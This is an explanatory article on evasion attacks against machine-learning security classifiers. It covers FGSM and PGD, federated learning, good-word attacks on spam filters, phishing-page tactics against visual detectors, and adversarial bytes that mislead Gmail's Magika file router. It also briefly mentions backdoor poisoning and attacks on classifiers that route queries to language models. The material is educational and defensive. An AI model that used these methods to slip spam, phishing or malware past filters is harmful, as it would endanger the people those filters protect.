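# Runtime misclassification attacks on machine learning used for security, and what federated training changes

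## What runtime misclassification attacks and federated learning are

A runtime misclassification attack makes a trained machine learning model give a wrong answer by altering its input, without changing the model itself. Researchers usually call the attack evasion and the altered input an adversarial example. The attack matters most when the model is used for security. A spam filter or malware detector decides which inputs to block, so an attacker may need only one wrong answer.

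Federated learning trains a model on data that stays with its owners. Each participant, such as a phone or a hospital, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the changed copy to a server, which combines the copies into one. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the method its name and its standard algorithm. Evasion happens after training, and it becomes a concern for federated learning when the resulting model is used for security.

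### Classifiers, loss and the decision boundary

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels. The input is a list of numbers $x$, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the count of certain words in an email. The classifier also has parameters $\theta$, which are numbers too, and a neural network may have millions of them. It uses $x$ and $\theta$ to compute a score for every label, usually scaled to behave like a probability, and returns the label with the highest score.

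Training sets the parameters. The developer collects examples whose correct labels $y$ are known and chooses a loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how badly the model does on one example. For neural networks this is often cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The training program then computes the gradient of the loss, a list of numbers that shows how fast the loss would rise as each parameter increases, and moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction. After many steps the loss stops falling, and the developer freezes the parameters and deploys the model.

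The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls these two periods the training stage and the deployment stage. The deployment stage is also called "runtime", "inference time" or "test time".

Every possible input can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in $x$. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each label, and the surfaces between the regions are its decision boundary. For a spam filter that counts only two words, the boundary is a line in a plane. For a small image of 28 by 28 pixels, it is a surface in 784 dimensions. Training places the boundary so that it separates the training examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that ordinary training does not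 require the function to resist deliberate changes to its inputs. The boundary may therefore run very close to normal examples. Evasion moves an input across the boundary while keeping it, for practical purposes, the same photograph or piece of malware.

### Evasion and the attacks it is confused with

Vassilev and colleagues define evasion as a deployment-stage attack that modifies an input so that it stays similar to the original but receives a label that suits the attacker. Their taxonomy sorts attacks by the damage done. An availability breakdown denies other people timely and reliable service. An integrity violation makes the system produce the outputs the attacker wants instead of those its owner intended. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information about the training data or the model. Evasion is an integrity violation, and it requires "testing data control", the ability to change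 the deployed model's inputs.

Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is still in training. The attacker either adds false examples to the training data (data poisoning) or tampers with the model's parameters (model poisoning). Model poisoning is most common in federated learning, where a hostile participant can send the server a harmful update. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) note in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, a review of federated learning, that evasion is sometimes mistaken for data poisoning because both involve manipulated data. The difference is that only poisoning changes the model's parameters.

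Backdoor attacks have features of both evasion and poisoning. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) gives the example of an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". The trained model behaves normally except that it also labels new pictures of green cars "bird" if they have the mark. Adding the mark at runtime resembles evasion because it alters the model's input. But the attacker planted this weakness during training, whereas ordinary evasion exploits a weakness in a model whose training was not tampered with. Vassilev and colleagues therefore classify backdoors as poisoning, and note that they are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data.

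| Attack | Stage | What the attacker controls | Damage, in NIST's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | The input to the model | Integrity |
| Data poisoning | Training | Part of the training data | Availability or integrity |
| Model poisoning | Training | The parameters, or updates to them | Availability or integrity |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training, then deployment | Training data and the later input | Integrity |
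| Privacy attacks | Mostly deployment | Queries to the model, or a copy of it | Privacy |

Privacy attacks instead try to learn about the training data. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a given record was in that data, which can itself be damaging if the data came from, say, a study of patients with a rare disease. Data reconstruction recovers the content of records. Federated learning adds a way to do this during training, known as gradient leakage, in which whoever receives a participant's update may be able to reconstruct the examples that produced it.

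NIST counts some attacks that need no mathematics as evasion. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of ID.me, an identity-checking company that found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020. People used masks, deepfakes or pictures of somebody else to try to claim unemployment benefits. They also describe a man in New Jersey who, according to federal prosecutors, wore wigs to get fake driving licences accepted by the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Most research, however, deals with attackers who compute the change they need.

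### How an attacker computes the change

Training a network changes its parameters to reduce the loss on fixed examples, while a gradient attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to increase the loss. Both use backpropagation to compute the gradient, so anyone who can train a network can also attack one.

The simplest version takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

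$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the model's frozen parameters. $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that pixel became brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, as +1 or −1 (or 0 where the pixel has no effect), and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the step. Every pixel that affects the loss therefore moves by the same small amount, up or down, in the direction that increases the loss.

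The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the limit on how far the attacker may change the input. FGSM measures change by the largest alteration to any single number in the input, called the max norm, so the limit is $\lVert x_{\text{adv}} - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$. In their best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph of a panda. Their budget was 0.007, equivalent to the smallest difference in brightness that an 8-bit image file can record.

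It is easiest to see why such small changes can be enough in a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average size $m$. If the attacker moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 0.1$, the total shifts by 0.1 in a model with 100 inputs and by 100 in a model with 100,000, although each input still changes by only 0.01. Random changes of the same size have little effect because they tend to cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks share this weakness because engineers build them to behave in largely linear ways so that they are easy to train. Vassilev and colleagues mention another explanation, that models rely on patterns in the data that predict the label but don't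 match anything in human perception.

A single step assumes that the loss keeps rising in a straight line, and often it does not. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM is a method built for speed, with no aim of finding the smallest change that works. The repeated form takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat it as a case of projected gradient descent, or PGD:

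$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

$x^t$ is the input after $t$ steps, and the gradient is taken at that point. The step size $\alpha$ is usually smaller than $\varepsilon$. $S$ is the set of changes that the budget allows, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves any input outside the budget to the nearest permitted point. For the max norm, this is clipping. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50 with a budget of 0.03 and steps of 0.01. Three upward steps bring it to 0.53. A fourth would bring it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53.

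Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and found that the runs ended at different places but with very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than PGD. If so, a model that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. The evidence came from two small image benchmarks, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes), and the experiments could not rule out a rare input with a much higher loss that gradient methods fail to find. The result still gives a reason to prefer PGD to FGSM as a test.

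Such tests produce two figures for a model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs it classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy can be far lower. One type of network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on MNIST had a clean accuracy of about 99 per cent, but FGSM with a budget of 0.25 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) cut its accuracy to about 11 per cent.

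The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples throughout training and trains the model on them with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues describe it as a contest in which an attacker chooses the permitted change that maximises the loss, and the developer chooses the model parameters that minimise this worst-case loss.

Max-norm budgets suit images, where every pixel can move a little in either direction, but they suit other kinds of input badly. A program must still run after the attacker has edited it, and an email must still carry its message, so the limit may instead be a number of added bytes or a list of the parts the attacker may change. Vassilev and colleagues report that image methods, applied unchanged to network traffic or similar data, produce lists of numbers that cross the decision boundary but correspond to no real traffic.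 In the physical world, the limit may be the surface the attacker can alter. In one early attack on face recognition, researchers confined the whole change to a printed pair of spectacle frames.

### What the attacker knows

Both formulas need the gradient, which depends on $\theta$. In the white-box case, the attacker has the whole model and can compute the gradient directly. In the black-box case, the attacker can only query the model and observe its outputs. Grey-box attacks fall between these two cases, for instance when the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameters.

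Definitions of "white-box" differ. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, and call someone who has the parameters without the data grey-box. In work on federated learning, an attacker generally counts as white-box if they can inspect the parameters. A participant in federated training normally has the full model but none of the other participants' data, so a malicious participant is white-box only under the second definition. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* also describes a "stale" white-box attacker, who took part in an earlier round of training and has the model from that round.

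An attacker who doesn't have the model's parameters has two main options. One is to query the model repeatedly, changing the input slightly each time and observing the output. This is easier if the model returns confidence scores, which the attacker can use to estimate the gradient, but it can also work with labels alone, by searching along the decision boundary. Vassilev and colleagues say recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

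Alternatively, the attacker can train or obtain a surrogate model that does the same job as the target, compute adversarial examples on it with full white-box access, and then present them to the target. The attacker can train the surrogate on the target's answers to queries, or on similar data without contacting the target. When an example made on one model also works against another, researchers say that it transfers. Examples transfer because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar decision boundaries. How often they transfer depends partly on the target's own vulnerability and partly on the surrogate's complexity.

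Transferred examples are usually weaker than those computed on the target. Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training to harden a CIFAR-10 network, which then classified 46 per cent of images correctly under their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64 per cent under black-box attacks with transferred examples. A partial success rate may still be enough for an attacker who needs to get only one malicious file through.

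### One round of federated learning

Federated training proceeds in rounds. McMahan and colleagues call the participants "clients" and the server's shared model the "global model". A round of their algorithm, Federated Averaging (FedAvg), goes as follows.

1. The server picks a random fraction $C$ of the $K$ clients.
2. It sends each of them the current global model, that is, the full list of parameters $w_t$. (The letter $w$ plays the part that $\theta$ played above.)
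3. Each selected client trains this model on its own data in the ordinary way. It divides the data into small batches, takes a gradient step for each batch, and goes through the whole set $E$ times.
4. The client sends its new parameters $w_{t+1}^{k}$ back to the server. The data stay where they are.
5. The server averages the returned models and so obtains the next global model, with which the following round begins.

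The averaging step gives more weight to clients with more data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n} \, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

In this formula, $n_k$ is the number of training examples that client $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total. McMahan and colleagues write the sum over all $K$ clients, which is exact when every client takes part. When only some do, the weights add up to one if the sum and $n$ include only the clients selected for the round. For example, if two clients with 300 and 100 examples return values of 0.2 and 0.6 for a parameter, its new value is ¾ × 0.2 + ¼ × 0.6 = 0.3. The server does the same for every parameter in the model.

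Averaging the parameters of separate networks does not generally give a working network. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit classifiers that had started from different random parameters and got a model worse than either. When the two started from the same parameters and then trained on different data, the average performed better than either. FedAvg relies on this effect by starting all clients in a round from the same parameters $w_t$.

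Differences between clients' data are a harder problem. One person's photographs or messages do not resemble a random sample of everybody's, so the data are heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). To test an extreme case, McMahan and colleagues sorted the MNIST digits by label and divided them among 100 clients so that most clients had examples of only two digits. Training still worked, but a network that needed about 20 rounds to reach 99 per cent accuracy on shuffled data needed more than 200 on the sorted data, with the same number of local passes and the same batch size.

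Clients come in two broad kinds. In cross-device learning, they are phones or similar devices, perhaps hundreds of millions of them, and any one may take part once or never. In cross-silo learning, they are a handful of organisations, most of which take part in every round. A cross-silo client has an up-to-date copy of the global model throughout training.

### Three claims about runtime misclassification

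The phrase "runtime misclassification" comes from *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies*, a 2020 survey by Enthoven and Al-Ars from Delft University of Technology. Their attacker is an insider, either a client or the server, because they assume that encryption protects the traffic between the two. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) also counts the communication channel as a possible source of attacks.

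Enthoven and Al-Ars classify attacks on federated learning by the attacker's goal, and distinguish four. Sample reconstruction recovers the actual training data of clients. Information inference draws more speculative conclusions about those data, such as whether a certain record was among them or what a typical member of a class looks like. Model corruption changes the model to the attacker's benefit, and covers poisoning and backdoors. The fourth goal is runtime misclassification, where the attacker tries to make the model err while in use. Of this last group they make three claims:

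- Attackers may use it to get around security measures based on machine learning.
- Federated learning is susceptible to it in much the same way as non-distributed machine learning, since a finished classifier works alike whoever trained it.
- It generally does not violate clients' privacy directly, since the attacker alters an input and gets back a label.

Each claim is qualified. The first is about what attackers may do and gives no success rate. The original wording of the second is "similar", so federated models could be somewhat easier or harder to attack. The third is limited by the word "directly", so it does not rule out indirect harm.

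In the survey's table of known attacks, the adversarial example is the only entry for this goal. It is listed as a white-box attack by a client, and it is the only client attack marked "passive". Enthoven and Al-Ars call an attack passive when the attacker does not need to adjust any part of the federated system, and they regard such attacks as generally impossible to detect. The table gives the attack's restriction as "limited practical use", which might mean that it seldom works outside the laboratory or only that few applications give anyone a reason to try it. The accompanying text is less reassuring. There, Enthoven and Al-Ars write that once a federated model is on people's devices, adversaries face "virtually no restrictions when crafting adversarial examples", and that such attacks "can be very effective" against a phone's face lock.

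## Spam and phishing filters evaded by simple means

Statistical spam filters were the first security measure based on machine learning that attackers evaded on a large scale. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) recount in *Adversarial Classification* that these filters worked well until spammers began adding harmless words to their emails and breaking up suspicious words with stray punctuation. Developers changed the filters to catch those tricks, and spammers found new ones.

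### How added words change a filter's score

Many of these filters used naive Bayes, which treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. During training, a program counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, and stores the logarithm of the ratio as the word's weight. Words that are more common in spam get positive weights, and words that are more common in legitimate mail get negative ones. The score of a message is a sum:

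$$\text{score} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_{i} \log\frac{P(x_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th word. The first term is the bias, which depends only on how common spam is overall. The filter blocks every message whose score exceeds a threshold. The method is "naive" because it ignores how words tend to occur together.

In an invented example, a filter adds the weights of a message's words to a bias of −1.5 and blocks the message if the score is above 0. A message containing "prize" (+2.1) and "transfer" (+1.6) scores 2.1 + 1.6 − 1.5 = 2.2, so the filter blocks it. If the score is the natural logarithm of the odds, 2.2 means odds of about nine to one that the message is spam. The spammer then adds a polite closing line with the words "meeting" (−0.9), "attached" (−0.8) and "regards" (−0.7). These lower the score by 2.4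 to −0.2, and the message passes with the offer of a prize still in it.

This is the linear model of the previous section, in which many small shifts in the right direction add up. The perturbation budget is the number of words the spammer is willing to add. The gradient of the score with respect to a word is that word's weight, so a spammer who has the list of weights can read off the best words to add. An outsider has to guess those words or find them by experiment, whereas every client of a federated spam filter would receive the weights with the global model.

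### Early experiments on spam filters

For a talk at the 2004 Spam Conference at MIT, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, tested ways to get spam past a filter. When he padded spam with random words, only 0.04 per cent of the messages got through. To find out which words helped, he sent himself the same message 10,000 times with different random words in each copy, according to Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), which cites a BBC report. He used the copies that arrived to train a second, "evil" filter, which gradually identified those words. A real spammer could learn which copies had arrived by putting a remote image in each one, but only if the recipient's mail program loaded such images.

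Graham-Cumming's work produced a list of good words for only one inbox. It included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", which puzzled some readers. In a February 2004 thread called *spam classification breaker*, a contributor to a python.org mailing list explained that a personal filter associates legitimate email with whatever words its owner's mail happens to contain. The contributor also described an easier trick, seen in real spam but very rarely. The spammer replies to something the victim has posted on a public mailing list and quotes the whole post, which almost certainly contains words that the victim's filter associates with legitimate email. Even this takes much more work than sending one identical email to millions of addresses.

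Writers on spam called such attacks "Bayesian poisoning", although getting a padded message past a filter that is already trained is evasion. The attack becomes poisoning if the owner later trains the filter on the padded messages, so that harmless words begin to count as signs of spam. Graham-Cumming's review *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Virus Bulletin, 2006) describes an experiment in which this happened and the filter became more likely to block legitimate mail.

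Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter. Each change to a message has a cost and each delivered spam earns something, so the spammer alters a message only if the lowest-cost change that evades the filter costs less than the gain. In their simplest test, each added word cost 1 and each delivered spam earned 20, so the spammer could add up to 20 words. The test messages were 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. A naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spams without an attack, and all 481 after the simulated spammer added the most effective words. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

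They then built a filter that takes the attack into account. For each incoming message, it identifies the original spams that a perfectly rational spammer would have turned into that text, and counts their probabilities as evidence of spam. When the spammer added words, this filter missed 93 spams, one fewer than the ordinary filter missed without any attack, and blocked no legitimate mail. It missed 164 when the spammer substituted synonyms.

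These results assume that the spammer knows every weight in the original filter and that each side knows the other's costs. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. The game also did not stabilize when Dalvi and colleagues ran it for several rounds. Words that the spammer had used heavily became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and after a round without use those words looked innocent again.

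The same year, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured what a spammer can do without knowing a filter's weights. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labelled. The maximum entropy filter also adds up weights, but chooses them to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10 per cent of legitimate mail, a high figure that they put down partly to users' labelling mistakes. They then counted how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

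Adding random dictionary words made an email look more like spam, because so many spammers were already doing it that the average dictionary word had become a sign of spam. Adding the most common English words helped, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them. Words that were frequent in ordinary English and rare in spam worked far better, and the best such lists needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. A spammer would have needed luck to choose the right source for the list, though, because Reuters news articles gave the best list against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy.

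A spammer who can send test messages through the filter can do better. The spammer takes one legitimate email and one spam, and changes the first into the second a word at a time until the filter's answer flips. This yields two messages that differ by one word, one that just passes the filter and one that is just blocked. The spammer then adds each dictionary word in turn to the blocked message and keeps the words that get it through. A longer version of the search compares these words with one another to find the strongest.

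| How the spammer finds the words | Naive Bayes: words needed (queries) | Maximum entropy: words needed (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Best list made without queries | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by querying | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words found by querying | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two, missing 31 per cent fewer spams. But it gave some words very large negative weights, and a spammer who could send queries needed fewer words to beat it. Lowd and Meek reckoned that sending 100,000 queries would be reasonable to get 10 million emails delivered, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

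Lowd and Meek found only one effective defence, frequent retraining. In a separate test with up to 100 added words per message, the attacks reduced the amount of spam blocked by 63 to almost 100 per cent. After they retrained both filters on correctly labelled attacked messages, an early form of adversarial training, the filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. Retraining works only if the filter's owner can do it faster than spammers can find new words, which Lowd and Meek said they assumed and hoped was the case.

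### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

A phishing email typically leads to a web page that imitates a known company's login page, and some detectors compare a screenshot of the page with the brands it might be copying. These detectors use image neural networks, the kind of model on which researchers developed FGSM and PGD. If criminals do use gradient attacks, phishing pages are a natural place to look for them.

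Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. Searching for "evasion" returned two reports, and searching for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. These counts are weak evidence on their own, because an attack enters such a database only if somebody notices it, recognises it as an attack on a model and reports it.

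Apruzzese and colleagues then examined the logs of a security company. Its detector combined several image classifiers, which identified logos, compared pages by appearance and looked for login forms. It scored how likely each page was to be phishing and sent pages with inconclusive scores to human analysts. In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages. The researchers considered the 40 websites that phishers imitated most often, for which 9,174 pages had gone to the analysts. Two of them looked through the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped once they had 100 candidates, after viewing about 4,600 pages. The pages they rejected had confused the detector for other reasons, such as a new logo or a shifting background that was missing from the training data.

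None of the 100 candidate pages seemed to need a gradient. Phishers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it on 20. Some pages had no company name (16), no logo (13), a different logo (12) or a stretched one (11). Phishers also layered several forms or images (10), put a pattern in the background (8), disguised the login wording, for instance by writing "Passwrd" (6), or masked part of the page (3). These counts total 147, so some pages combined several tactics. Many of the changes stop software from reading the text in an image, and phishers have used such tricks for decades.

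The sample contains only pages for which the detector's score was inconclusive, so it would miss well-made adversarial examples, which the detector would confidently score as harmless and never send to the analysts. The researchers also chose candidates by eye, which is a poor way to find changes designed to be invisible. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can prove from a finished page how its maker arrived at it, and that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. The study does show that simple tactics were common and had some success against a commercial product.

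### Why attackers take the cheapest route

The explanation that Apruzzese and colleagues give is economic, and it resembles the rule for the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game. A phisher wants passwords and has no interest in the model itself. Suppose a simple trick succeeds with probability $p_s$ and costs $c_s$ per page, a gradient attack succeeds with probability $p_g$ and costs $c_g$, and a page that gets through is worth $V$. The gradient attack pays only if

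$$(p_g - p_s)\,V > c_g - c_s$$

The better a simple trick works, the less a phisher gains from a more sophisticated one. In a hypothetical example, a successful page is worth $50, a blurred logo works 40 per cent of the time, and a computed perturbation works 60 per cent of the time. The perturbation adds an average of $10 per page, so the phisher should spend at most that much more on it than on blurring the logo.

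Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who wrote that computing an adversarial example takes few resources compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks with no telltale marks in common. Berlin also asked why a defender should prioritize this threat when so many attacks of more common kinds already get through.

The classifier may also be only one of several obstacles. At Facebook, a spammer's post has to get through four layers of defence. The first looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual patterns of activity. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kind of model that research papers usually attack. A blocked spammer typically cannot tell which layer was responsible, and the first layer stops the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks rely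 on.

Evading a filter also takes skilled labour, which query counts don't measure. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the records of a 2021 competition in which contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but evaded seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector. The winners, a team of two, used only 320 queries but made their last submission on day 42. The third-placed contestant worked alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth-placed team sent 9,982, probably with a program that needed little human effort. The winners had first planned to train a surrogate model on the detectors' answers, but that takes many queries and the rules rewarded using few, so they relied on their knowledge of HTML instead.

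Gradients are still worth using for criminals when the potential gain is large, when simple tricks stop working, or when the model is easy to obtain. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) presents an example from Gmail in which they are worthwhile.

### Evidence from later studies

Later research on phishing pages mostly supports the argument. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors, six of them on more than 451,000 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023, and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some phishers had removed the login form that a detector looks for, and others had deleted the logo or changed its colour. Other pages had logos or layouts that the models represented much like harmless ones. Gradient attacks are meant to produce this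 effect, but a designer can also produce it by copying another site's style.

Many phishing pages got through because the detector was out of date. Phishpedia, one of the systems tested, finds the logo on a page and compares it with a stored collection of logos. It caught 74 per cent of the pages that imitated brands in its collection, and 88 per cent after Ji and colleagues added about a hundred logo images. When they included pages imitating brands that the collection lacked, the figure fell to 70 per cent. As with the spam filters, keeping the model current provided much of the protection.

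Ji and colleagues also made their own altered logos. Both visible edits and computed perturbations seriously weakened the detectors that rely on logos, and the attacks transferred from one detector to another. Gradient attacks would therefore work against these systems, though phishers seem not to need them. The collection is incomplete, because the researchers' program could open only 6.1 million of the 15.7 million web addresses it started with, which had been reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group. Many of the pages had already gone offline.

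Crude changes that get a phishing page past a detector could still alert its visitor, but familiarity with the brand gives the visitor little protection. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports a user study in which people who said they visited a brand's website more often were worse at recognising phishing, probably because they were overconfident.

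Phishers do not have to invent simple tricks themselves. Gannon (2025), in *Phishing Kits Uncovered*, a threat report from the email security company Cofense, notes that many evasion methods come built into the kits that criminals buy. Kits make simple evasion cheaper, and they could one day do the same for gradient attacks, because one developer could write the tool and spread the cost across all the buyers.

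Apruzzese and colleagues observed that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a machine learning system that detects network intrusions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites this observation but adds no new field data.

*A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, provides the best view of attacks that fully evaded the filters. It covers 5,181 malicious emails that reached employees of five companies between January and October 2024. Every one had passed all the companies' commercial filters before an employee reported it and an expert confirmed that it was malicious. The sample therefore includes attacks that the automated defences had judged clean, which were missing from the logs in Apruzzese and colleagues' study.

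The methods were also mostly simple. At least 270 emails had a long run of line breaks and random text after the fraudulent request, similar to the padding used twenty years earlier. Another 35 contained QR codes with stray characters in front of the web address. Phones ignored the extra characters and opened the page, but two of three leading email security products failed to find the link.

The most common method kept the phishing page from reaching the classifier. Of 1,267 emails that led to password-stealing pages, 943 used Cloudflare Turnstile, a free service that websites use to keep out automated visitors. That can include security scanners. Adversarial training doesn't help when a scanner is blocked, because the model never receives the page.

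One trick resembled an adversarial perturbation. On 167 pages, a short piece of code shifted every colour by 4 degrees on the colour wheel, which a visitor would hardly notice. Boulila and colleagues suggest that the shift could defeat tools that compare pages by appearance. But it was the same on every page and required no access to a model.

Boulila and colleagues could not tell which trick had got a given email past the commercial filters, because they had no access to the filters' inner workings. Their sample also depends on employees reporting suspicious emails, so it leaves out malicious emails that deceived both the filters and the people who read them. The five companies received more than 60 million emails a month, of which staff reported about 14,000 as suspicious and experts confirmed about 500 as malicious.

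## Malware sent past a file-type classifier in Gmail

In February 2024 Google published Magika, a neural network that identifies file types. Gmail was already using it to decide how to scan attachments. Milad Nasr and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google then used gradients to attack it. They report in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that changing a few bytes of a file was usually enough to make Magika misidentify it, and they describe the defence Gmail adopted as a result.

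### How Gmail chooses a scanner

Nasr and colleagues describe malware detection in three phases. A fast program compares the attachment with signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. If nothing matches, a router identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. The specialised scanner looks for subtler signs, such as harmful code hidden in a PDF. The router saves computing power. In *Magika*, Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) report that Gmail's attachment scanner handles hundreds of billions of files a week, too many to run every specialised scanner on each one.

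A file has no reliable label of its type. Anyone can change its extension, and a sender can forge the opening bytes that programs usually use to recognise its format. Older tools identify types with handwritten rules, which can be brittle. In one example from Fratantonio and colleagues, the standard Unix tool classified a line of JavaScript as plain text until they deleted the spaces around an equals sign.

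Magika replaces the rules with a neural network of about one megabyte. It reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file, however long the file is. The version in the 2024 paper computes a probability for each of 113 types and returns the most probable type that clears a confidence threshold, or a generic label if none does. On 1.2 million test files, it had an average F1 score of 99 per cent. (F1 combines the share of a tool's answers that are right with the share of each type's files that it finds.) The best older tool scored 88 per cent on the types it supported.

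In ordinary use, the better router made Gmail safer. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that every day Magika sends several million files to scanners for Microsoft Office malware that would otherwise have gone without that scan. But the later phases now depend on the router's answer. If the router is right with probability $r$, and the right and wrong scanners catch a malicious file with probabilities $d_{\text{right}}$ and $d_{\text{wrong}}$, then the chance of catching it is

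$$D = r\,d_{\text{right}} + (1-r)\,d_{\text{wrong}}$$

In an invented example, a PDF scanner catches 95 per cent of malicious PDFs, and a scanner built for Windows programs catches 5 per cent of them. If the file-type classifier chooses the right scanner 99 per cent of the time, Gmail catches 94 per cent of the malicious PDFs. If an attacker reduces the classifier's accuracy to 10 per cent, Gmail catches only 14 per cent, although neither scanner has got worse. The attacker only has to fool the classifier, a small network that its designers never trained to resist attack, and does not have to disguise the malicious code from the scanner built to find it.

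### Earlier attacks on file-type detection

Routing was a weak point long before anyone used a neural network for it. Jana and Shmatikov (2012), in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, tested 36 antivirus scanners with simple, well-known viruses. They changed only the data that describes a file's type and structure, not the viruses' code. They found 45 ways to make a scanner misread a file that the victim's computer would still open correctly, and every scanner failed against some of them. Three of the attacks also got past the scanner Gmail used at the time, even though the researchers knew nothing about it.

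Criminals have used the same weakness. In *Where the Polyglots Are*, Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024) searched reports of real attacks for polyglots, files that are valid in two formats at once. They found 30 polyglots and 15 attacks that relied on them, including one connected to the North Korean group Lazarus. A detector that recognises only the harmless format may never check the other for malware. The paper also cites an earlier test in which four commercial products missed all 199 malicious files that were both a picture and a Java program. Koch and colleagues suspect that the products failed to identify the file type correctly, but could not prove it.

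Cruder methods also still work. SC Media's *SVG attachments used in widespread phishing campaign* describes a campaign that ran from June to August 2026, in which the senders evaded initial scanning by labeling image files that contained code as plain text. None of these attackers needed to compute gradients, which fits the view that criminals avoid doing so.

The same weakness affects the classifiers that some services use to select which language model answers a query. *RerouteGuard* (2026) describes how an altered query can make such a classifier select a more expensive, weaker or less secure model.

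### Why the published model gave white-box access

Google released Magika's code and trained parameters for anyone to use in its announcement *Magika* (2024). In the same post, Google said it used Magika to route files from Gmail, Google Drive and Safe Browsing to security scanners. An attacker could therefore learn from one page where the model was in use and where to download it.

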